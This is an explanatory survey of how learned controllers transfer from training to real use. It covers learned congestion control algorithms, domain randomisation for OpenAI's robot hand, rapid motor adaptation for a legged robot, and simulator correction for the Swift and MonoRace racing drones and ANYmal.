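In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) of the University of Sussex tested the published models of Orca, Sage and Astraea against Cubic and BBRv3 in an emulator. The experiments covered 6,270 flows and 404 hours. They also included PCC Vivace, which has no trained network and adjusts its rate by trial and error during the transfer.

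In the basic fairness test, two flows with the same base RTT shared a 100 Mbps link, and the second started a quarter of the way through the first one's run. The researchers compared the flows' goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives, over the last 500 round trips. They tested base RTTs of up to 200 milliseconds and three buffer sizes.

| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
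|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Less fair than Cubic | One flow gets over twice the other's share | Fairer than Cubic at some RTTs only |
| Sage | Less fair and erratic at several RTTs | Fair | Fair |
| Astraea | Fair up to 140 ms, less so at 160–200 ms | Same | Same |
| Cubic | Fair | Fair | Less fair |
| BBRv3 | Fair | Fair | Very unfair |

Astraea became less fair when delays exceeded its training range. Long delays make control harder for any algorithm because feedback arrives later, but Cubic and BBRv3 stayed fair at the same delays with the two smaller buffers, so delay alone does not explain the drop. Sage performed poorly with a buffer size absent from its training, which Mazilu and colleagues consider the likely cause. Orca's unfairness is harder to attribute to its training range because its reward never included fairness.

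However, Astraea's performance did not drop sharply at the edge of the range. When one flow had a base RTT of 20 milliseconds and the other up to 200, Astraea shared the link almost equally and did better than every other controller, although one flow was outside the range. With four flows all at 200 milliseconds, it settled quickly on a very unequal division in which the flow that started first kept its bandwidth. Bandwidth had a similar effect to delay, with Astraea the fairest controller between 40 and 100 Mbps and less fair at bandwidths outside its training range.

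Some learned controllers could also share a link unfairly with Cubic. With a base RTT of 100 milliseconds and a buffer of one BDP, Orca took nearly the whole link when it started first, but shared it fairly when Cubic started first. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that in the second case Cubic had already filled the link, so Orca could not measure the true base RTT or the full bandwidth. With buffers of one and four BDP, Sage and Astraea instead gave up most of their bandwidth to a single Cubic flow. Astraea did so because its reward penalises delay whether or not Astraea caused it.

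### When the path changes

The learned controllers did worst when bandwidth and base RTT both changed during a transfer. Mazilu and colleagues ran a single flow for 300 seconds and every ten seconds drew a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new base RTT between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Over 50 runs, Cubic came closest to using the available bandwidth, with BBRv3 slightly behind. Astraea achieved less than half the optimum, Sage had the lowest average, and Orca's sending rate collapsed after a large rise in base RTT.

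Orca and Astraea compare the current RTT with the lowest they have observed and treat any increase as a queue. Suppose a route change raises the base RTT of a 100 Mbps path from 40 to 120 milliseconds. An 80-millisecond queue would cause the same increase. A queue would require a smaller window, but the longer path needs a window three times as large because its BDP has tripled. The 500-kilobyte window that filled the old path now delivers only 33 Mbps, and shrinking it lowers the rate further without reducing the delay. Cubic avoids this mistake because it ignores delay, and BBRv3 avoids it because it regularly remeasures the base RTT.

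This is a dynamics shift. According to Mazilu and colleagues, the training environments of Orca and Astraea included changes in bandwidth but never in base RTT, so training did not require either policy to learn the difference.

Another test held the base RTT at 100 milliseconds and instead varied the bandwidth and a random loss rate of 0–5%. All three learned policies did slightly better than in the first test, while Cubic's rate stayed low and BBRv3's collapsed, though Vivace outperformed the learned policies. Random loss does not depend on how fast the sender transmits, whereas congestion loss rises with the sending rate, and Jay and colleagues argue that a policy can learn to use recent history to tell the two apart. In a separate test with four flows, Sage added the least delay of any controller when the buffers were large, and Astraea also kept delay low, while Cubic and BBRv3 built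 up long queues.

Chen and colleagues found more evidence in favour of learned controllers. They trained an adversary to reduce a controller's use of a link as much as possible by varying the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps, with a limit on how abruptly the bandwidth could change. Compared with random variation under the same limit, the worst cases cut Orca's use of the link by 12 percentage points. Canopy, a related controller whose training includes formal verification, lost 7 points. Cubic lost 19, and three other conventional algorithms lost between 17 and 30.

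The two sets of results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues kept the link delay at 10 milliseconds and did not measure fairness. Their adversary therefore left out the changes in delay that hurt the learned controllers most at Sussex. Retraining Orca on the adversary's bandwidth patterns is a possible remedy. It raised Orca's use of the link under attack from 85% to 92% and changed its performance in ordinary conditions by less than 1%. A natural next test would use a similar adversary that controls delay.

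### Fair queuing and forgiving measures

Liao and colleagues had reported that Astraea stayed fair well beyond its training range, at up to 200 Mbps and 200 milliseconds. Mazilu and colleagues offer one possible reason for the disagreement. They found that the emulated links in Astraea's published code used fair queuing, in which the bottleneck keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn. This gives an equal share to every flow that sends enough data, even when one flow's controller would otherwise crowd out the rest. When they tested Astraea with a single shared queue, it still settled quickly, but not always on equal shares.

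They could not confirm that fair queuing was active in the published experiments. Aurora's result suggests it was not active in all of them, since fair queuing should have protected the flows that Aurora starved.

The choice of measure may also explain part of the difference. Liao and colleagues used Jain's index, which for n flows with throughputs x is

J = (Σx)² / (n Σx²)

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all shares are equal. The reported values are above 0.95 in every condition, but a 61% to 39% split between two flows also scores 0.95. The goodput ratio used at Sussex would be 0.64 for the same split, which looks much less fair. Liao and colleagues left the index out of Astraea's reward because it is insensitive near equality, though they still used it to report their results.

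### Simulators that stop the clock

Packet-level simulators can also hide the delay caused by a model's computation. Their clock jumps from one scheduled event to the next and does not advance while a neural network computes its answer. In *Emulation vs Simulation*, Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues (2026) point out that even a very slow model's action therefore takes effect at the instant of the observation. On a real computer, the state of the computer network has already changed by the time the model answers. A policy trained in such a simulator first encounters this delay in real use, and the example of the delayed correction showed how badly a rule tuned without delay can behave.

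The size of the effect depends on the path and the software. Astraea's inference program adds about 2 milliseconds, which Liao and colleagues say does not affect performance. That delay is small compared with a base RTT of 100 milliseconds but would matter more on a path with an RTT of a few milliseconds. The computation required can also limit deployment. In their tests, an 80-core machine could not support 1,000 Orca flows, a limit that would not show up in a simulator that stops its clock while the controller computes.

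Valentine and colleagues compared simulation with emulation for low-orbit satellite networks, where satellites move at about 7.5 kilometres per second and the network path keeps changing. They built six controllers, including Cubic, BBRv3 and Orca, in a simulator and ran them in an emulator with the real Linux networking code. At first, BBRv3 behaved differently in the simulator, which lacked parts of that code. Adding pacing, which spreads packets evenly over time, brought the simulated and emulated results closer, and adding Linux's timer-based loss detection helped further, though small differences remained.

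With these additions, simulation and emulation mostly agreed on how well a single flow followed changes in bandwidth, delay and loss. They also gave similar fairness results for most controllers, but Orca was much fairer in simulation. The simulator did not necessarily cause this difference, because the simulated Orca was a different policy, which the researchers had retrained with another learning algorithm. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the stopped clock. Valentine and colleagues attribute Orca's slow response to a changing path mainly to its inputs and reward. The comparison strengthens this explanation, because the retrained version has the same inputs and reward and responded just as poorly.

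### Evidence from real paths

The Sussex experiments used emulation, and most of the tests had only a few flows. They show that these controllers can fail outside their training ranges, but not whether the controllers fail on the open Internet or how often users would meet such conditions. Mazilu and colleagues chose emulation because researchers cannot control or fully observe the buffers, routes and competing traffic on a real path, so failures there are hard to explain or repeat.

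Tests of Sage and Astraea on real network paths are more encouraging, but the controllers' own designers ran them, in 2023 and 2024. Yen and colleagues sent traffic between servers in 16 American cities and 13 locations abroad, with base RTTs from 7 to 237 milliseconds. On the intercontinental paths, Sage delivered 1.4 times Orca's throughput with similar delay. Liao and colleagues sent single flows from home connections to Amazon's data centres. Between continents, Astraea averaged 732 Mbps, more than four times the highest bandwidth in its training, while Orca averaged 236 Mbps.

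These tests measured speed and delay, but not fairness to competing flows. Mazilu and colleagues also found that Astraea can use links far outside its training range, so the two kinds of evidence agree where they overlap, but they found that it doesn't stay fair on those links. No randomised trial on the scale of Puffer's seems to have tested any of the four controllers. There may also be few chances to observe them in everyday traffic, since Ferreira (2024) reports that most new congestion controllers on the Internet are variants or extensions of classical algorithms.

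## A robot hand trained in randomised simulation

Orca and Astraea treated the extra delay of a longer route as queueing delay because their training never varied the base RTT. Domain randomisation is meant to prevent such gaps. Engineers randomly vary the simulator's physics, images and delays and train one policy on all the versions, hoping that the real system will resemble something in that range. The best-known test of the method is OpenAI's work on a robot hand, which began in May 2017. A simulated hand could solve a Rubik's Cube within two months. Irpan (2019) noted in a commentary that the real hand took another year to turn a solid block and 14 more months to manipulate the cube.

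### Turning a block

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors that pull on tendons. The policy had to turn a block lying on the palm to within about 23 degrees of a target orientation, and was then given a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. Motion-capture cameras tracked the fingertips and, in most tests, the block. In the other tests, a second neural network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras.

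The simulator was a rough copy. It applied torque directly to the joints instead of through tendons, and it treated soft contacts as rigid. Training therefore maximised the expected return over a whole distribution of simulators:

maximise over π: E[ J(π, λ) ], with λ drawn from P

Here λ is the list of simulator parameters, J(π, λ) is the return of policy π in the simulator with those parameters, and P is the distribution that supplies a new λ for each episode. The policy does not receive λ as an input. Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well on it and still fail on an unusual combination of parameters, and that combination might be the closest to the real hand.

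| Group | What varied |
|---|---|
| Physics | Object size (±5%), masses (±50%), friction (±30%), joint damping (0.3 to 3 times the standard value), motor strength, joint limits, gravity |
| Delay and actuation | A 50% chance for each motor of acting one step (80 milliseconds) late throughout the episode; uneven step lengths; noise in the commands; slack in the tendons |
| Sensing | Errors in measured positions; markers that vanish for a second |
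| Vision | Camera position (±1.5 mm) and angle (up to 3°), number and brightness of lights, colours, shininess, contrast |
| Disturbances | Random pushes on the object |

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies to find out which of these variations mattered, leaving out some or all of the variations for four of them. They ran each policy ten times on the physical hand and interleaved the trials in case the hand changed during the experiment.

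| Training simulator | Median targets in a row | Mean | Range over ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 13 | 18.8 | 1–50 |
| No sensing noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1–45 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 | 1–7 |
| No delay, slack, command noise, marker loss or pushes | 2 | 3.5 | 0–16 |
| No variations | 0 | 1.1 | 0–6 |

The gap between the first and last rows is far too large to be due to chance, but ten trials are too few to tell whether the first two differ. Sensing noise seemed to matter more when the cameras located the block: leaving it out then lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Each row comes from a single trained policy, so the trials do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

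Randomisation narrowed the sim-to-real gap but did not close it. The policy trained with all the variations reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 on the hand. Randomisation also made training much slower. Reaching the same performance in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience (50 hours of computing) with full randomisation, and three years (an hour and a half) without it.

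### Automatic domain randomisation

Engineers had to tune the 2018 randomisation ranges through repeated trials on the robot. When the group ran the same policy again the following year, its median number of consecutive successes fell from 13 to 2. The researchers had by then changed the hand, for example by extending the rubber on its fingertips, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) suggests that such changes caused the drop.

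Their answer was automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which sets the ranges during training:

1. Every parameter starts at a single value, measured on the real hand where possible, so there is only one simulator.
2. The algorithm picks a parameter and one end of its range at random. It fixes the parameter at that end and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. It runs the current policy there and records the number of successes.
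4. Once it has enough results for that end, it compares their average with two thresholds. Above the upper one, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step. Below the lower one, it moves the end back inwards. Otherwise the range stays as it is.
5. Between these tests, the policy trains on simulators drawn from the full ranges.

Suppose the block's width can vary between 50 and 60 millimetres. The algorithm tests the policy on 60-millimetre blocks and raises the upper limit if the policy succeeds often enough. By the end of training, the width varied by about 16% either way, and gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s².

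Akkaya and colleagues measure the spread of the ranges as the average of ln(high − low) over all parameters, so a rise of 0.69 means the typical range has doubled in width. They tested the policies on the block task, again with ten trials each on the real hand.

| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
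| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, 2018 ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The third and fourth policies give the cleanest comparison, because they trained for the same 14 days with the same settings and differed only in their randomisation ranges. They scored about the same in simulation, but the ADR policy did five times as well on the hand. The last policy's further gain is harder to interpret, because it had wider ranges but also more computing power and months of training, during which the group kept improving the simulator and the network.

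ADR also needed long training to work well. An early copy of the 14-day policy, saved after 15 hours, had a median of 0.5 on the real hand, and one saved after four days had a median of 2. In a separate experiment in simulation, policies trained on fixed wide ranges from the start learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew, and the policy with the widest ranges took longest.

### The Rubik's Cube

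A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out how to solve the puzzle and passed the moves to the policy one at a time. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. The neural networks learned only perception and manipulation, which were the hard part for a robot. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, considered turning the faces much harder than turning a whole cube.

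In each of ten trials, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it by the same fixed sequence, which takes as much manipulation as solving it. The full sequence had 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Almost every position needs fewer than 26 quarter turns, so the full test was harder than most real solves. The best ADR policy completed the sequence in two trials and got at least halfway in six. Reaching halfway is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports these results as success rates of 20% for a maximally difficult scramble and 60% for simpler ones. Both rates come from the same ten attempts at one scramble, and with so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 56% and 26% to 88%.

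These results also relied on a cube with internal sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the angles came from the cameras instead, the same policy got halfway in two trials and never finished. Only the policies trained for months got far with the cube. After two weeks of training, the policy with the 2018 ranges averaged 1.8 moves and an ADR policy averaged 3.8, though ten trials are barely enough to establish that difference.

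Randomisation greatly improved the vision network's accuracy on real images. A network trained without it had an average error in the cube's orientation of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is no better than random guessing. Training with randomisation raised the error on simulated images to 6.5 degrees but reduced the error on real ones to 7.8 degrees.

### Memory as a way to identify the physics

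The policies were recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. They can use it to infer the current physics from recent steps. For example, if a finger moves less than commanded, its motor may be weak or slow to respond, and the policy can adjust later commands to compensate.

In the delayed-correction example, the compromise gain of 0.5 had an average return of about −2.2 across the versions with and without the delay. A policy with memory can do better by correcting the full error once and checking the next reading. If the reading has fallen to zero, there is no delay, but if it has not changed, the measurements are late and the policy should wait instead of correcting again. Starting from rest, this rule scores −1 in both versions, the best possible return in either.

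On the real hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues' recurrent policy had a median of 13, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two policies without memory. Without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned the simulated task equally well, so memory seems to help specifically when the physics is uncertain. However, the hand trials took place at different times, so changes in the hardware may have affected the comparison. The later collapse of the 2018 policy shows how much such changes can matter.

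Akkaya and colleagues looked for inference more directly in 10,000 simulated trials. The policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, which settled at around four seconds. Erasing the hidden state mid-trial without changing the physics slowed the next flip, after which the policy sped up again. Changing the physics but keeping the hidden state also slowed the policy and caused more failures than the erasure did, as expected if the policy was still acting on its old estimate. The speed analysis counted only trials that reached 50 flips, so the improvement did not come from difficult simulators dropping out.

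The researchers also trained a small network to predict physical properties from the policy's hidden state. At the start of a trial, its predictions were no better than chance. After about five seconds, it correctly classified the block as larger or smaller than average in 83% of cases for a policy trained on wide ranges, and in 68% for one trained on narrow ranges. Its predictions of the cube's mass were right only 50–60% of the time, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the faces slowly.

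Such a readout proves that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. The erasure test is better evidence of use, though the hidden state probably also tracks how fast the cube is moving, which is not among the policy's inputs. Together, the two tests make a good case for inference in simulation, but the evidence from the real hand is weaker.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) made the inference a separate component and applied the method to a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. In the first of two training stages, carried out in simulation, an encoder network compressed 17 numbers describing conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength into eight numbers, z. The policy learned to choose its actions from z and the robot's current state.

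A real robot can't measure those 17 numbers, so the second stage trained an adaptation module to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the correct z, which makes this ordinary supervised learning. As in DAgger, the training data came from the learner's own behaviour, here walking with the module's poor estimates of z. On the robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

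The OpenAI policies had to learn to remember the physics through reward alone, whereas the adaptation module has an explicit target, the encoder's output z, rather than a list of physical properties. If two combinations of friction and payload require the same walk, the encoder can give them the same z, and the module does not have to distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that took the history directly as input. It walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, and the robot's computer could run it only ten times a second.

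In the reported trials, the robot walked on sand, mud and hiking trails and through tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70% of trials on steps along a trail and 80% of those on piles of cement and pebbles, although its training included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. These rates are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the adaptation module contributed.

### Hand-picked ranges, caution and missing physics

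ADR largely removes the need for people to guess the ranges, and the 14-day comparison on the block is good evidence that its ranges transfer better. But engineers still choose which parameters to vary, where to start and what score counts as success. The ranges grow until the policy starts to fail, with no check against the real hand, so much of the training may cover conditions that never occur. Careful modelling also still helped. Akkaya and colleagues report that a more accurate model of the finger joints improved performance significantly.

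Kumar and colleagues raise a different objection, that training over wide ranges trades performance for robustness and makes a policy overcautious. The hand did better as its ranges grew, but this is weak evidence against the objection, because the score counted successes before a drop or a timeout, and a slow, careful policy loses little on that measure. The flip times are more informative, and suggest that a policy with memory is slow mainly at the start, before it has identified the physics. However, no test compared its final speed with that of a policy trained for exactly those conditions.

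Randomisation cannot vary an effect that the simulator lacks, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and temperature, which both change how a robot moves over time, among the effects that simulators usually omit. The 2018 hand sometimes got stuck when the edge of an object caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. It also managed only a few rotations in a row with a sphere, possibly because the training had not varied anything related to rolling.

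As a partial remedy, Akkaya and colleagues added disturbances that didn't represent any particular effect. In each episode, a neural network with random, untrained weights altered the policy's commands and pushed on the cube. This worked better than training an opponent to disrupt the policy, but the comparison was between simulators, so the benefit on the real hand is unknown. They also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and prodded the cube with a pen. The hand still managed several flips and turns under each condition, though they kept no counts. Random disturbances may cover many effects missing from the simulator that behave like a push or a distorted command. For larger errors, engineers can measure the real system and correct the simulator.

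### Dexterous hands in 2026

Researchers still use ADR to train robot hands. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses patterns from human hand postures to guide a policy's exploration. It used ADR to train policies on a cube-turning task from DeXtreme, a 2023 project with the four-fingered Allegro hand. The best policy averaged 12.3 successes in a row in simulation.

Tests on real hands have become larger. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares several methods on six real tasks, including hand-chosen ranges, ADR and ranges proposed by a language model. Each method gets 50 trials per task in each of three training runs, and two judges score the trials without knowing which method was used. Every simulation-trained method also gets 48 hours of graphics-processor time. The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it may not suit ADR, whose advantage at OpenAI took days to appear. The 14-day block policy used roughly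 2,600 processor-hours, if a quarter of OpenAI's usual scale meant eight of its 32 processors. Newer processors and simulators do far more in an hour, so the two budgets are not directly comparable.

The range of usable sensors has also grown. The 2018 policy did not use the hand's touch sensors because their readings depended on temperature and air pressure as well as force, which made them hard to simulate. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on simulated touch and joint-torque readings and ran it on a real five-fingered hand without further training. They report that the hand could hold objects with a commanded force and turn them in its grasp. They believe it is the first multi-fingered hand to control its grip this way after training only in simulation.

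Even so, transfer from simulation is less advanced for robot hands than for walking robots. A paper posted under the same title six months earlier, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), notes that walking robots trained in simulation are already widely used in industry, while the transfer of in-hand manipulation is "not fully addressed". Most working robots still use simple grippers with two parallel jaws.

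## Racing drones and walking robots: correcting the simulator with measurements

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for a wide range of possible machines. Engineers can instead measure the one machine they have and change the simulator to match it. They usually do this by system identification, which means recording how the machine moves and then choosing the masses, friction and drag that make the simulator's predictions fit the recordings. If the simulator's equations leave out an effect, better values won't supply it, but engineers can train a model to predict the remaining error, called the residual, and add its output to the simulator's.

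Swift, a racing drone built at the University of Zurich with Intel, relied on both methods. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced it against three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates and a 75-metre lap (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

### From camera to motors

Human pilots in this sport steer by live video from a camera on the drone. Swift carries a tracking camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The tracking camera combines its images with these measurements to estimate the drone's position, velocity and orientation 100 times a second, a technique called visual-inertial odometry. Errors accumulate, especially when fast flight blurs the images, so the estimated position drifts. To correct the drift, a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images, and Swift uses a map of the track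 to work out its position from where the gates appear. A Kalman filter then combines this estimate with the one from odometry, giving more weight to the more certain of the two.

The policy is a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. It receives 31 numbers describing the drone's estimated state, the corners of the next gate and the previous command. It returns a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives, and conventional flight software converts them into motor signals.

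Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They rewarded it for moving towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and giving smooth commands, and penalised it for crashing. Training ran for 100 million steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation. The team had already fitted the simulator's aerodynamic forces to flight recordings and reproduced the flight software's motor signals to within 1%. They also modelled the drop in battery voltage during flight, but they did not randomise the physics.

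### Fitting the residuals

The correction took six steps:

1. The first policy flew the real drone around the track. Motion-capture cameras in the room supplied the drone's true state, because the policy had no training with the errors of the onboard estimate.
2. The team compared the drone's measured acceleration with the simulator's prediction. If the simulator predicted 30 m/s² and the drone achieved 28, the residual was −2.
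3. They compared the onboard estimates of position, velocity and orientation with the motion-capture readings.
4. They fitted one model to the errors in motion and another to the errors in estimation.
5. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.
6. The new policy flew with the onboard sensors alone.

The errors in motion were largely repeatable, so a simple model was enough. It finds the five recorded moments most similar to the current one and averages their residuals:

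a = a_sim + (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)/5

Here a_sim is the acceleration from the original simulator, and similarity depends on the drone's state and the commanded thrust.

The estimation errors varied from flight to flight, so an average would have hidden most of them. The team used Gaussian processes, which fit a range of plausible error curves to the data. They drew one curve for each simulated flight, so an error that started on one side persisted for a while, as real drift does. Independent noise at every step would mostly cancel out and so would not reproduce the drift that can carry a drone into the side of a gate.

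These corrections took three real flights, about 50 seconds in total, though that figure may not include the recordings used for the aerodynamic and battery models. A second round of measurement and training changed the lap time in simulation by only about 0.02 seconds, so the first round seems to have corrected most of what this method could.

### Tests in simulation

Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much the residual models mattered by comparing Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the track with ideal physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, and the conventional controller was the quickest. When the simulation included either realistic estimation errors or more accurate aerodynamics, Swift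 still finished, but none of the alternatives could complete a lap.

Swift had an advantage in this comparison because only Swift had used real flight data. The alternatives completed more of the track when the team gave them the estimation-error model too, but only Swift completed it reliably. The simulated errors still came from the same fitted model that Swift had trained on. The tests therefore show that a policy can learn to cope with known errors, but they don't show how closely the model matched the real ones, for which the races are better evidence.

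### Races against three champions

Each race lasted three laps, and the human pilots had a week to practise on the track. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its overall win rate was 60% (15 of 25 races), with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 79%, which is too wide to establish that Swift would beat these pilots more often than not. The evidence that Swift was faster is stronger, because its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent. However, the human pilots sometimes chose to fly slowly, for example to protect a lead.

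Four of Swift's ten losses came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. The collisions with opponents had little to do with the simulator's physics or the accuracy of the residuals. The policy received no information about the other drone, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind.

Swift also had some physical advantages. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots average 220, and it had an inertial sensor, which the pilots lacked. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

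### ANYmal's motors

Swift's residual models followed a project on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) corrected one component of the simulator, the actuators that move the joints.

Apart from its actuators, the robot was fairly easy to simulate, because its stiff limbs and good bearings behave much as textbook physics predicts. In each of the 12 joints, a motor drives the limb through a spring, which protects the gears from impacts but makes the response time depend on the size of the movement. Several layers of software and electronics add delay. The policy commands a joint position, but the resulting torque depends on quantities the robot can't measure, such as the motor's speed.

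Hwangbo and colleagues replaced this whole chain with a small neural network. It predicts a joint's torque from the joint's velocity and the difference between its commanded and actual position, each taken at the present moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. To collect training data, the team moved the feet in simple wave patterns while pushing the robot by hand. Recording all 12 joints at once gave more than a million samples in less than four minutes.

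An idealised actuator, which delivers any requested torque at once, had an average error of 3.55 newton-metres on recordings held back from training, compared with 0.74 for the network. Both did worse on data from the trained walking policies, with errors of 5.74 and 0.97. The policies moved the joints differently from the wave patterns, so the controller itself caused a small distribution shift.

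Whether the robot could walk depended on the actuator model used in training. Policies trained with the idealised actuator or with a detailed hand-built model could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. The hand-built model included several sources of delay, and the team had tuned it for more than a week. The limbs shook violently, probably because the simulators did not represent the delays correctly. This is the same kind of failure as the overshooting in the one-step-delay example. All three policies had the same training procedure, so the comparison isolates the effect of the actuator model.

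After training in the simulator with the network included, the physical ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record and close to the 1.58 it reached in simulation. In a test with the same commands, it used about 30% less torque than it did with the best existing controller. A separate policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions tested, including one almost upside down.

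### Conditions without measurements

A residual model's accuracy depends on the recordings it is built from. Suppose a drone's recordings stop at 20 metres per second and it later flies at 28. The five most similar recorded moments are all close to 20, so the model applies the correction for that speed. If the force missing from the simulator grows with the square of speed, as air drag roughly does, the right correction is almost twice as large. The model's output doesn't show the error, because there are always five nearest moments, however far away they are.

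ANYmal's actuator network had a similar weakness. Hwangbo and colleagues found that the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally, even during policy training, unless the movements used to train the network covered a wide range of frequencies. The failure was therefore easy to notice before anyone used the real robot.

A change of track is a bigger problem for Swift. Its estimation errors depend on the camera's view at each point of the course, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe them as specific to the environment, the track and the sensors. As with Fugu's in-situ training, a model fitted in one place may not work in another. A new course would require new flights and, with this method, another room with motion capture.

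The system can also fail when the lighting changes, because the gate detector and the estimation-error model both depend on the track looking as it did during data collection. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest collecting data under varied lighting, which would restore some of the breadth of domain randomisation. Battery voltage also varies with temperature and age, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, so a model fitted to fresh batteries would overestimate the thrust available from old ones.

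Experience with ANYmal suggests that some corrections last longer. Its policies ran unmodified for more than three months, during which the robot gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. The team had trained them on 30 simulated robots with varied masses and dimensions, which probably helped with the extra weight. A model of the actuators also remains relevant in a new place because the robot carries the actuators with it, whereas much of Swift's estimation error depends on the room.

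### Abu Dhabi without motion capture

In the April 2025 competition of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), every team used the same type of drone, with one camera and an inertial sensor. The rules banned external positioning systems, which Swift's correction required, at every stage, including preparation. Delft University of Technology won with MonoRace, a system that Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *MonoRace*.

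Without motion capture, the Delft team could not fit residuals as the Zurich team had. They instead built a simpler simulator around measured values, some of which they obtained by removing the drone's propellers and throwing it spinning into the air. They then randomised the physics, varying most parameters by 40–50% in either direction. On the fastest lap, the forces on the real drone sometimes differed from the basic model's predictions by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable.

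The simulator predicted real completion times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it lacked realistic errors in the position estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues had modelled these errors, but Bahnam and colleagues instead reduced them on the drone. The camera sat on a flexible mount and shifted after crashes and repairs, so the team flew a lap with one of their safer policies and used the recording to recalibrate the camera. A program used the estimated flight path and a map of the gates to draw where each gate should have appeared in the images. It then adjusted the assumed camera angles to maximise the overlap between the drawn and observed gates. In one test on real flight data, 40 attempts raised the overlap from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, and brought the angles to within about 1 degree of a standard calibration.

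Hard turns caused another error. Thrust and vibration together exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity, after which its readings became unreliable and the position estimate quickly went wrong. The team replaced the measured acceleration with the simulator's prediction whenever the two differed too much. One policy crashed in two of four flights without this substitution and completed all three flights with it. Seven flights are too few to measure the improvement, but in a reconstruction of a failed flight, the corrected estimate followed the drone's true path into the gate.

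MonoRace succeeded with a randomised policy, although the randomised policy in the Zurich simulations could not finish a lap. The two teams randomised different simulators, and MonoRace's policy also depended on an estimator that its team had repeatedly corrected with flight data. Randomisation handled the uncertain physics, and measurements dealt with much of the sensing error.

MonoRace completed two laps of the 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds and reached 28 metres per second. It won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. It finished the first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the two human pilots who raced for the runner-up place took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. None of its three opponents has a recorded finishing time against it, and MonoRace has no recorded time for the final. Because each round was a single race, the tournament is better evidence of speed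 than of reliability.

The team's policies show a trade-off between speed and reliability. The fastest policy was trained with narrower randomisation ranges than the most reliable one for some important parameters, such as 15% rather than 40% for the motors' top speed. The most reliable policy succeeded in 88% of 43 flights but needed about 23 seconds for the two laps. This fits the objection that wide randomisation makes a policy overcautious, although the policies also had different rewards.

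Software made a large difference even with identical drones. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's system, which reached 43 km/h in the main time trial, compared with about 100 km/h for MonoRace. According to Blasting News' *Anduril lancia l'AI Grand Prix* (2026), the American defence company Anduril also based its AI Grand Prix on identical drones, with a final planned for November 2026 in Ohio.

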